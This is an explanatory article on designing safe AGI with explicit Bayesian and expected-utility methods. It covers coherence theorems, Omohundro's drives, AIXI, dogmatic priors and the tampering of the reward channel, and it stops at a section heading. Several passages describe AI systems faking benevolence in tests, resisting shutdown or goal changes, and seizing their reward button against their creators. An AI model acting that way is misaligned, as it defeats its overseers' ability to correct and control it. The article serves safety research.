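# Building friendly AGI by explicit rational or Bayesian design, and objections to its feasibility

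## What explicit rational and Bayesian design means

Friendly artificial intelligence (Friendly AI) is advanced AI that reliably benefits people and does not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, coined the term around 2000. It belongs to the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. One family of proposals for making such a system safe holds that its makers should write down its goals and rules of reasoning, and should understand both. Most of these proposals take the rules from Bayesian probability, for deciding what to believe, and expected utility theory, for deciding what to do. They range from AIXI (2000), a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent, to Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI (2025). Critics have doubted throughout that anyone could build an AGI this way.

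### Friendly AI as Yudkowsky defined it

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This definition concerns outward behaviour and, he wrote, implies no particular inner mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. It therefore leaves open how such a system should be built.

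It also covers every AI past the planning threshold, including those far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky expected that machines might reach that level quickly by improving themselves. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is not very clever or believes something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not restrain such a system by force.

Nobody can list the right behaviour for every situation in advance, and Yudkowsky required that a Friendly AI not need such a list. He illustrated this with an imaginary planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents but disagree about the factual question of which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller there would have the goal of fewer accidents, find out which side is safer, and direct the cars to that side.

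The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2001 book and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to use a narrower definition. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while it improves itself. This definition emphasizes the machine's internal workings, which makes explicit design seem the natural route. The link with Bayesian reasoning is older. Yudkowsky listed "Bayesian programmer-affirmed supergoals" among the contents of the first draft when he announced it in an April 2001 mailing-list message, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*

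### Explicit design and training

Today's leading AI systems are produced by training. Their developers set up a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, and choose an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. An algorithm then adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the network's mistakes on an enormous number of examples. No programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which people write the instructions by hand, and describes the inner workings of the trained models as poorly understood. The *Resources for Chapter 2* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same contrast in the heading "Grown, Not Crafted".

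*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, illustrates the practical difference with a hypothetical bank that uses a learning algorithm to screen mortgage applications. The algorithm has no access to the applicants' race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, the bank may never find out why. If it is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, an auditor can inspect it and may discover that it relies on whether applicants once lived in poor districts.

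The Bayesian network in this story also learns from data. It differs from the neural network in that a person can read what it has learned, but readability is a matter of degree. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) concedes that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes, none of them matching a human concept, may be no easier to read than a large neural network. The post also leaves open how 100,000 logical rules would compare with 100,000 nodes. Some proposals for explicit design also use neural networks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, group proposals for explicit design under "safety by design" and observe that most of them either avoid neural networks or depart far from the standard training recipe. Scientist AI is in the latter group.

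### Bayes' theorem

A Bayesian reasoner holds each belief to a degree, which it expresses as a probability between 0 and 1. If several hypotheses exclude one another and between them cover every case, their probabilities must add up to 1. The probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence comes in is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' theorem gives the step from one to the other, and the step itself goes by the name of Bayesian updating. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$:

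$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test for it misses 2% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of the people who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the test flags 98 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. The probability that someone who tests positive is ill is therefore 98/1,088, or about 9%. The formula gives the same number: 0.98 × 0.01, divided by the sum of 0.98 × 0.01 and 0.10 × 0.99. The test is fairly good, but healthy people are so much more common that false positives outnumber true ones by about ten to one.

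The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. If the same person takes a second test, and its errors are independent of the first test's errors, another positive result raises the probability from 9% to about 49%.

The prior matters a great deal. In a hospital ward where half the patients have the disease, a positive result from the same test would mean a 91% chance of illness. The theorem gives no rule for choosing priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a lasting split over this "problem of the priors". Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is consistent with the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians want further rules, such as spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

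A reasoner that gives the true explanation a prior of zero will never arrive at it, however much evidence comes in, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. It will only grow confident in the least bad of the wrong explanations. The assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses is called realizability. It is harmless in the medical example, where a person either has the disease or does not, but it is a strong assumption for a machine that has to form hypotheses about the whole world.

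### Utility and expected utility

Probabilities alone do not tell anyone what to do. For that an agent also needs a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes each of them:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

An ideally rational agent, on this theory, picks the action with the highest expected utility.

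The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility is therefore 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it.

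If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, the order of preference stays the same. But carrying the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. Anyone who specifies a machine's goal in this form therefore has to get the relative sizes of the numbers right, as well as the ranking of the outcomes.

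When the two theories are combined, new evidence can change the walker's action without changing the utility function. With the first set of utilities, if a new forecast lowers the chance of rain from 60% to 40%, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 6, and the walker should now leave it. The same was true of the traffic controller, and this is a large part of the approach's appeal to someone designing an AGI. The goal is in one place, where people can inspect it, and in principle the machine can learn any amount without the goal drifting.

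### Three separate claims

This programme contains at least three ideas, and a person can accept one and reject another. People who argue for or against it often treat it as a single idea.

**The design claim** is that an AGI can be safe only if its makers wrote down and understand its goals and reasoning. This does not require Bayesian methods or a utility function, so someone could accept the claim and build a machine out of hand-written logical rules.

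**The rationality claim** is that the design should follow the ideal of a rational agent or a perfect Bayesian reasoner. No real machine can match this ideal, but it defines what the machine should approximate. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that such a target is useful because people who understand ideal Bayesian inference could ask a highly capable system to find better approximations to it. Without probability theory, they could ask only for good ways to revise one's confidence, without knowing exactly what that meant. The rationality claim is also separable from the design claim, because a developer might *train* a neural network to approximate Bayesian answers, as Bengio proposes.

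**The timing claim** is that people can finish such a design before somebody builds a dangerous AGI by other means. Early writers on Friendly AI already worried about this. In a summary in *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair writes that programmers with little understanding can build an AI by brute force if they have enough computing power, whereas a Friendly AI depends on understanding. Every increase in computing power therefore makes the unsafe project easier relative to the safe one. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that the theoretical work should begin at once, even if smarter-than-human AI was decades away.

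### The original case for explicit design

The argument for the design claim starts from the limits of testing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a toaster. Its designer imagines people putting in bread and makes it safe for that use, but it may catch fire if someone puts in a cloth. This is tolerable because people use toasters in only a few ways. An AGI would work across thousands of kinds of situations, including some no human has ever encountered, and its makers cannot imagine them all, let alone test them.

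A capable search process also finds solutions its makers did not know existed. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection, was used to design an oscillator. It turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the board's seemingly relevant features would not have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that when mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing and a feeling that things will be fine are not enough, and developers also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well.

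A system that has goals is also harder to test. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it and it would never achieve its goals. Safe and unsafe systems would then both be expected to behave well in tests, so in Bayesian terms good behaviour would be very weak evidence for safety. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. Recognising a test falls well short of scheming to pass it, but it undermines the assumption that behaviour during a test is a fair sample of behaviour afterwards.

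If testing is not enough, the alternative is to inspect the program itself. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not prove that it would win, and they could not predict its moves, since a machine whose moves they could predict would have played no better than they did. But they could read the program and see that it searched for winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want an AGI's makers to check what it is trying to do in the same way, because they cannot check everything it will do. The methods available when Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote did not allow this for an opaque neural network, so it seemed natural to build a system whose goals its makers can read.

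That step is less secure than the argument about testing. The design claim holds only if people can build a readable AGI and nobody learns to read the opaque kind. MIRI already listed early methods for extracting readable rules from neural networks in 2013, and recommended investing in them as well as in transparent designs. The post also quotes the computer scientist John Fox's warning that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions of use. The oscillator illustrates this too, since neither a proof about an idealised circuit board nor a simulation would have revealed the radio.

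### The kinds of objection

Some objections are technical. The ideal reasoner needs more computation than any machine can supply, an approximation may lose its guarantees, and the true hypothesis may not be among those the reasoner considers.

Other objections are philosophical, and most of them challenge the claim that such a design is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to ends. But it lists four major challenges to the idea that the theory covers all rational preferences: infinite value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Two separate questions are whether human values fit into a utility function at all, and who would get to write it.

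The practical objections concern time and money. Training has produced the most capable systems so far, and a developer who gives it up may fall behind. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers must sacrifice to make a system safe, often performance. Their example of a prohibitive tax is a rule that people should build only AI at the 2010 level. Such AI could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the rule.

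## The ideal rational agent as a blueprint: coherence arguments and AIXI

A developer could specify an AGI's goals and rules in many ways, so starting from an ideal of rationality that no real machine can reach needs justification. Advocates have given two reasons. The first is that an agent that departs from the ideal can lose things it values and get nothing in return, which is a flaw by its own standards. The second is that a powerful system would tend to find and remove such flaws, so the ideal also serves as a forecast of what advanced AI will be like, whoever builds it. Yudkowsky cautiously forecasts that people will be unable to identify in advance any particular incoherence in a strongly optimised agent, though he does not expect the agent to be perfectly coherent.

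### Money pumps and the expected utility theorem

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from the year before, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose this traveller will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city and starts in Chicago with $300. She goes to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. Every move looked like an improvement, but she is back where she began with $270. After ten laps she has no money left. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

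A ranking without loops stops this pump. But a ranking gives only the order of the outcomes, and the umbrella example showed that the sizes of the utilities matter too. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about where those sizes can come from. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it assumes four axioms:

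- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

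An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

In the umbrella example, the first walker gave 10 to being dry and free, 5 to being dry but encumbered, and 0 to being wet, so she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a gamble with a 50% chance of staying dry without it. With a 60% chance of rain, her chance of staying dry without it is only 40%, so she takes the umbrella. With the second set of utilities, 8, 4 and 2, the point of indifference is (4 − 2)/(8 − 2), or one chance in three, so a 40% chance is enough to leave the umbrella behind. The utilities therefore represent which risks a person would accept, and the theorem guarantees that one set of numbers will cover all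 of them.

The theorem does not concern exploitation, though people often cite it as if it did. It shows only that the agent chooses as if it calculated utilities, not that it actually calculates them. Getting from "agents who violate an axiom lose out" to "agents will maximise expected utility" requires a separate money pump for each axiom, and the traveller's money pump supports only transitivity.

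### Omohundro's prediction

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on the kind of agent von Neumann had described. The argument covers any system that acts to achieve a goal, whether it was built with neural networks, logic or evolution. A change to the system's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so the benefits of an improvement, or the damage from a mistake that alters its goal, last indefinitely. The system therefore has reason to study itself before making any change, and to state its goal clearly so that later versions will pursue the same goal.

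It also has reason to remove its own irrationalities. Markets and natural selection tend to remove irrationalities too, but Omohundro points out that they act only on weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A system that can read its own code can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. He concludes that if this search continues, the limit is a rational economic agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and maximises expected utility.

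Omohundro illustrates the dangers of a rational agent with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. More computers and energy would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it would resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they appear unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

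He doubted that designers could counteract them by forbidding self-modification. A capable machine that gains from changing its code will look for a way around a locked operating system. If its makers give it an aversion to editing itself, it might build a second machine to do the forbidden computation. He allowed exceptions to the drive to keep one's goals. An agent might, for instance, adopt a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would hurt its own interests, and let its rivals see this desire because the threat would deter them.

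An agent that protects its utility function will do so whether the function is good or bad. This provides the goal stability that MIRI wanted from a Friendly AI, but the designer has to get the function right before the machine is strong enough to defend it.

### Does coherence imply dangerous goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that the conclusion "it will maximise a utility function" rules out no behaviour. For example, if a robot only twitches, a utility function over its whole history could give 1 point for each step on which the robot does what it in fact does, and 0 for any other action. Over 100 steps the robot would score 100, the maximum. It is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, though it gathers no resources and would not resist being unplugged. Similarly, the traveller is perfectly coherent if she values going round in circles.

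The trick relies on letting utility depend on entire histories, including the agent's own actions. If utility depends only on how the world ends up, circling is wasteful again. So the argument that advanced AI will be dangerous needs another premise, that such AI will care about outcomes. Shah accepts that there may be good grounds for this premise, such as that people want machines that get results, but he denies that it follows from the mathematics.

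Yudkowsky replies that the premise was never in doubt. He argues that training that grades a system on later results will weed out strategies that run in circles and will not produce an infinite preference for circling. This is a reasonable view of training by reward, which developers do use, but it depends on facts about developers and their methods. Katja Grace (2021) argues instead that even if coherence rules out no behaviour, pressure towards it can make some behaviours more likely than others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* leaves open the possibility that this pressure exists but is too weak to matter.

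Shah's objection weakens the forecast much more than the blueprint. Anyone who writes down a utility function will have to keep it fairly short, and Shah himself expects an agent that maximises a short, explicit function to pursue goals most of the time. Designers who write such a function would therefore be deliberately building the kind of agent Omohundro warned about.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the completeness axiom instead. Suppose someone cannot choose between a job as a violinist at $51,000 a year and a job as a nurse. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar a year for either job would decide it. More likely, even an extra $1,000 would not. She then has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, so the theorem does not apply to her.

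Such people can fall for a money pump. Suppose she holds the violin post at $51,000 and swaps it for the nursing post, since she prefers neither. Someone then offers her the violin post at $50,000, and since she again prefers neither, she swaps back and has lost $1,000 a year. But her preferences did not require either swap. Thornley proposes that she block the pump with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the violin post at $50,000, because she gave it up at $51,000, and stay a nurse. If she can foresee the offers and her strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes her act against a preference.

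Defenders answer that Thornley asks too much of the phrase "coherence theorem", which they apply to any result of the form "an agent that avoids this sort of self-harm has that sort of consistency". The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has also defended a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms, including completeness, though his arguments for the other three assume completeness. Thornley seems to be right that an agent can avoid sure losses without ranking everything, so an agent with gaps in its preferences need not be irrational. A designer might want a gap between continuing to run and shutting down, because a complete ranking gives the agent a reason to fight for one or the other.

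### Preferences in trained language models

Since 2025 there has been some evidence on whether systems not designed as rational agents become more like them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two events it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated each question with the events in both orders to get a probability for each choice.

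They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility, and also a variance to allow for inconsistent replies. For any two outcomes, let $d$ be the gap between their average utilities and $s$ the square root of the sum of their variances. The model should then choose the better one with probability

$$P = \Phi(d/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, this comes to about 84%.

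The fit improved as the models grew. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a loop like the traveller's fell below 1%, compared with 25% if each preference were decided by a coin flip. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its prizes. In a separate test with free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

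The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied some disturbing values that no developer had written down. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from these answers that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The results also bear on Omohundro's drives, and the evidence is mixed. Larger models disliked outcomes in which their own preferences had changed, as he would predict, but they also disliked outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, which he would not expect. Mazeika and colleagues caution that these findings do not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

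There are two reasons not to read the study as confirming the forecast. First, a question that permits only A or B cannot reveal a preferential gap, because a model that finds two outcomes incomparable still has to pick one, and over many repetitions it will look indifferent. The study measures completeness by how decisively a model answers, which is a different property from the one Thornley doubts. Second, GPT-4o discounted future money along a hyperbolic curve, as people do. Agents with such curves typically reverse their plans as a date approaches, so in this respect greater scale moved the models away from the ideal and toward a human pattern.

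### How AIXI works

The coherence arguments describe a rational agent's preferences but do not specify its beliefs or planning. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, specified both in 2000 with AIXI, a complete mathematical definition of an agent for any task.

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime, but it does not know what produces the percepts.

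AIXI's hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning every process that a computer program could simulate. If a computer can simulate all physical processes, these include every physically possible world, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote. The worlds may change over time and may contain other intelligent beings.

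The prior gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed this rule in the 1960s as a precise version of Occam's razor. It solves the problem of the priors by stipulating that every hypothesis starts with a probability above zero and that simpler hypotheses start with higher probabilities.

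The agent updates the programs' weights using Bayes' theorem. For example, an agent facing a lever might consider only three programs. The 5-bit program pays out on every press, the 7-bit program on every other press, starting with the first, and the 9-bit program three times before stopping. Their weights are 1/32, 1/128 and 1/512, which become 76%, 19% and 5% when scaled to add up to 1. If the lever then pays out three times in a row, that refutes the 7-bit program. The other two keep their ratio of 16 to 1, so the agent is now 94% confident that the next press will pay out.

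**Planning.** The agent imagines each action it could take, each percept that might follow, its best response to each of those, and so on to the end of its life. It chooses the first action of the best plan:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k\Big]\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Here $a$ stands for actions, $e$ for percepts, $r_k$ for the reward at step $k$, and $m$ for the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The term $\xi$ is the combined weight of all the programs that would produce those percepts in response to those actions:

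$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\text{ begins with }e_{1:m}}2^{-|p|}$$

$U$ is the universal computer that runs the programs, and $|p|$ is a program's length. Programs that contradict the agent's past experience drop out of the sum, so the formula needs no separate step for Bayesian updating.

The formula also determines when AIXI experiments. Suppose one lever always pays 0.5, and another has a 0.3 probability of paying 1 on every press and a 0.7 probability of never paying. With one press left, the familiar lever is better, since its expected payoff is 0.5 and the new lever's is 0.3. With ten presses left, the familiar lever yields 5. An agent that tries the new lever first earns 10 if it pays, and 4.5 if it doesn't and the agent switches back. The expected total is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 6.15, so the agent tries the new lever. AIXI has no separate bonus for novelty,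 and it stops exploring once it expects to gain nothing from what it might learn.

### What AIXI proves, and what it costs to compute

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when rewards are averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is optimal only in this average sense, and that another agent may do better in a particular world. If a computable rule generates the data, the number of prediction mistakes AIXI makes is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for that rule. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable world, so it meets the realizability assumption if the real world is computable and AIXI stands outside it.

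This gave the rationality claim a definite standard. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hutter used the average to score the intelligence of any agent, with AIXI scoring highest. AIXI also let researchers ask what an extremely capable agent would do with a given goal before anyone had built one.

Nobody can build AIXI. To weigh a program, the agent has to know whether its output matches experience, but some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these. An approximation can improve steadily by running more programs for longer, but doing this by brute force is impractical. There are about 10³⁰ bit strings of length 100, which is roughly the length of a twelve-letter word. A machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years, and ten more bits would multiply that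 by 1,024. The AI researcher Pei Wang argues that AIXI's assumption of unlimited resources disqualifies it as a model of intelligence.

An agent that gives up universality and reasons over a fixed list of variables still faces a hard computational problem. A Bayesian network with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion possible states, and one with 300 has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some algorithms avoid listing the states, but in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the right probability to within a fixed margin is also NP-hard.

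The standard reply is that these theorems concern the worst case. If the network is a tree, with no loops among its connections, exact inference is fast. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation than the worst-case bounds suggest. They also list, among recent achievements of AI, candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time the hardest cases must take. A refutation would mean the worst cases can be solved in less time than conjectured, but it would not by itself give NP-hard problems a fast general algorithm.

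The reply is a good one for capability, because computational hardness applies to every kind of machine and trained networks perform well without solving the worst cases. It is less convincing for safety. The Bayesian ideal was attractive because its answers came with a guarantee, which an approximation that is usually close does not have. A designer who relies on such an approximation needs to know that the dangerous cases are not among the hard ones.

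### A prior that evidence never corrects

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists long treated this as a minor problem, because a program in one language will run in another if you put an interpreter of fixed length in front of it. That argument is sufficient for pure prediction, where a bad choice of language adds only a limited number of mistakes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such protection exists for an agent that acts. Suppose an agent can stay put and receive a reward of 0.2 per step, or explore. It believes that exploring leads to a reward of 1 per step with probability 0.1, and otherwise to 0 forever. Exploring is worth 0.1 per step on average, so the agent stays put. Even if exploring would in fact yield 1 per step, the agent will never find out, because staying put yields 0.2 in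 either case. After a million steps, it still gives exploration a 10% chance of success.

The agent loses four-fifths of the reward it could have had, even though it follows Bayes' theorem perfectly and gave the truth a respectable prior. A longer life does not help as it did with the levers, where a failed experiment used up only one press, because a failed experiment here loses all future reward. The agent would explore only if its prior for success exceeded 0.2.

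Leike and Hutter turned this into a general construction, which they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, however foolish, one can choose a programming language that gives great weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward forever once it deviates. An obedient agent sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so it never gets evidence against the punishing one. If the punishing world has ten times the weight of all other worlds combined, or 91% of the total, the agent will obey as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1 for doing so. Even if every other world gave the maximum reward of 1 for disobeying, the expected reward would be only 0.09.

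Such an agent can do worse than chance. If it earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its dogma leads it to predict only one digit in three correctly, it scores a third, while coin flips would average a half. AIXI can therefore score close to the bottom of Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale, where they had ranked it highest, if the scale and the agent are based on different languages. There is even a language for the scale in which doing nothing gets nearly the highest possible score. Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, concluded that AIXI is a relative theory because its performance depends on the choice of language.

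AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it does take. In a class of environments where every mistake can be undone, a Bayesian agent with a long enough horizon also approaches the best possible behaviour.

These languages are contrived, and one remedy is to allow only natural ones. Markus Müller made a serious attempt to define naturalness in 2010, but Leike and Hutter report that it failed because the quantity it relied on does not exist. Another remedy is to force the agent to explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent, and its average performance approaches the optimum whatever the language. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which makes this remedy a poor choice for an AGI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still presents the dogmatic prior as a limit on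 what one can prove about AIXI.

The construction shows that a bad prior can ruin a perfect reasoner, but it doesn't show that an ordinary prior would. That may still be enough to worry a designer. Explicit design was supposed to put everything that matters in the utility function, where people can inspect it, but here the choice of programming language, which sets the prior, determines what the agent does.

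### Seizing the reward signal

AIXI tries to maximize a number that it receives through a channel. If people control the channel and press a button when the agent does well, the agent will learn what pleases them. It will also consider programs in which it controls the button itself. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, while taking over the button earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step for good. Over 20 steps, work earns 14 and takeover earns 10, but over 100 steps, work earns 70 and takeover earns 90. Takeover earns more beyond about 33 steps, so an agent that plans far ahead will prefer it. After that, the people who might take the button back are a threat. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the more general claim that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

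A chess robot whose utility is the number in its "games won" register will simply increase the number. Omohundro compares this to rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. His remedy is to define utility by what people want to happen in the world, so that changing the register doesn't raise utility.

Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, developed this idea as a model-based utility function. The agent infers the state of the world from its observations, then applies its utility function to the inferred state. If it wants a clean room, covering its camera with a picture of one does not help, because its world model includes the dirty room behind the picture.

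An agent that has learned its utility function from human values can also change the humans until they are easy to please. Hibbard proposes evaluating the world at one time by the values that people held at another. If the agent must judge 2040 by the values of 2026, it gains nothing by persuading everyone in 2040 to love squalor. But this rule may hold the agent to values that people later have good reasons to abandon.

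Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that the agent should be uncertain about its utility function. It keeps a set of candidates, gives each a probability in the light of its whole history $h$, and chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Reward is now evidence about the goal, not the goal itself, so the agent learns nothing about what people value by pressing its own reward button.

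These repairs remove the incentive in its simple form, but they make the designer's job harder. Hutter's reward channel was crude, but it didn't require people to specify what they wanted. Under Hibbard's scheme, the designer has to specify which states of the agent's world model count as a clean room. Hibbard also expects future systems to learn models too complex for people to understand, in which case the designer may not be able to find the room in the model. Under Dewey's scheme, the designer has to write the rule for $P(U\mid h)$, and a mistake in that rule is a mistake about the agent's goal.

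Researchers are still working on replacing AIXI's reward channel. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* develops the mathematics for a version of AIXI that maximises any continuous utility function of its history. Because such general agents are meant to succeed in so many environments, it is difficult to prove that they converge on good behaviour.

### Universal agents and trained networks

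Some recent theory concerns AIXI's other idealisations. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) extends the definition to quantum information. The original definition also places the agent outside the world it acts in, so *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

More surprisingly, AIXI has turned out to be linked to the language models that explicit designers had hoped to avoid. A network trained to predict text is penalised according to how low a probability it assigned to each next word. The same penalty measures how well the network could compress the text, and Solomonoff's prior defines the ideal compressor. Genewein and colleagues therefore regard such training as a resource-limited approximation of how AIXI predicts. They cite results suggesting that the predictor could in principle do most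 of what AIXI does. Developers would then add search and planning, as they already do when they turn language models into agents.

If this is right, the rationality claim may be true even though the design claim is false, because people would get something like the ideal agent by training, with its goals and prior hidden in a network instead of written in a formula. The results about AIXI, including those about seizing rewards, would roughly apply to it. Genewein and colleagues call their arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and note that current models are weak at robust planning and continual learning. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build one. They acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that someone may build a superintelligence before anyone connects it to modern AI.

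## Creating Friendly AI (2001): a goal system that treats its programmers as evidence

AIXI takes its goal from a reward channel, and the proposed repairs require a designer to correctly specify the goal, or the rule for inferring it, in advance. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky assumed that the designers would get this wrong. He wanted a machine that starts with a rough idea of Friendliness, treats its programmers as a source of information about Friendliness, and corrects that idea as it learns. Eventually the machine should also be able to correct its own design.

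### One goal and many beliefs

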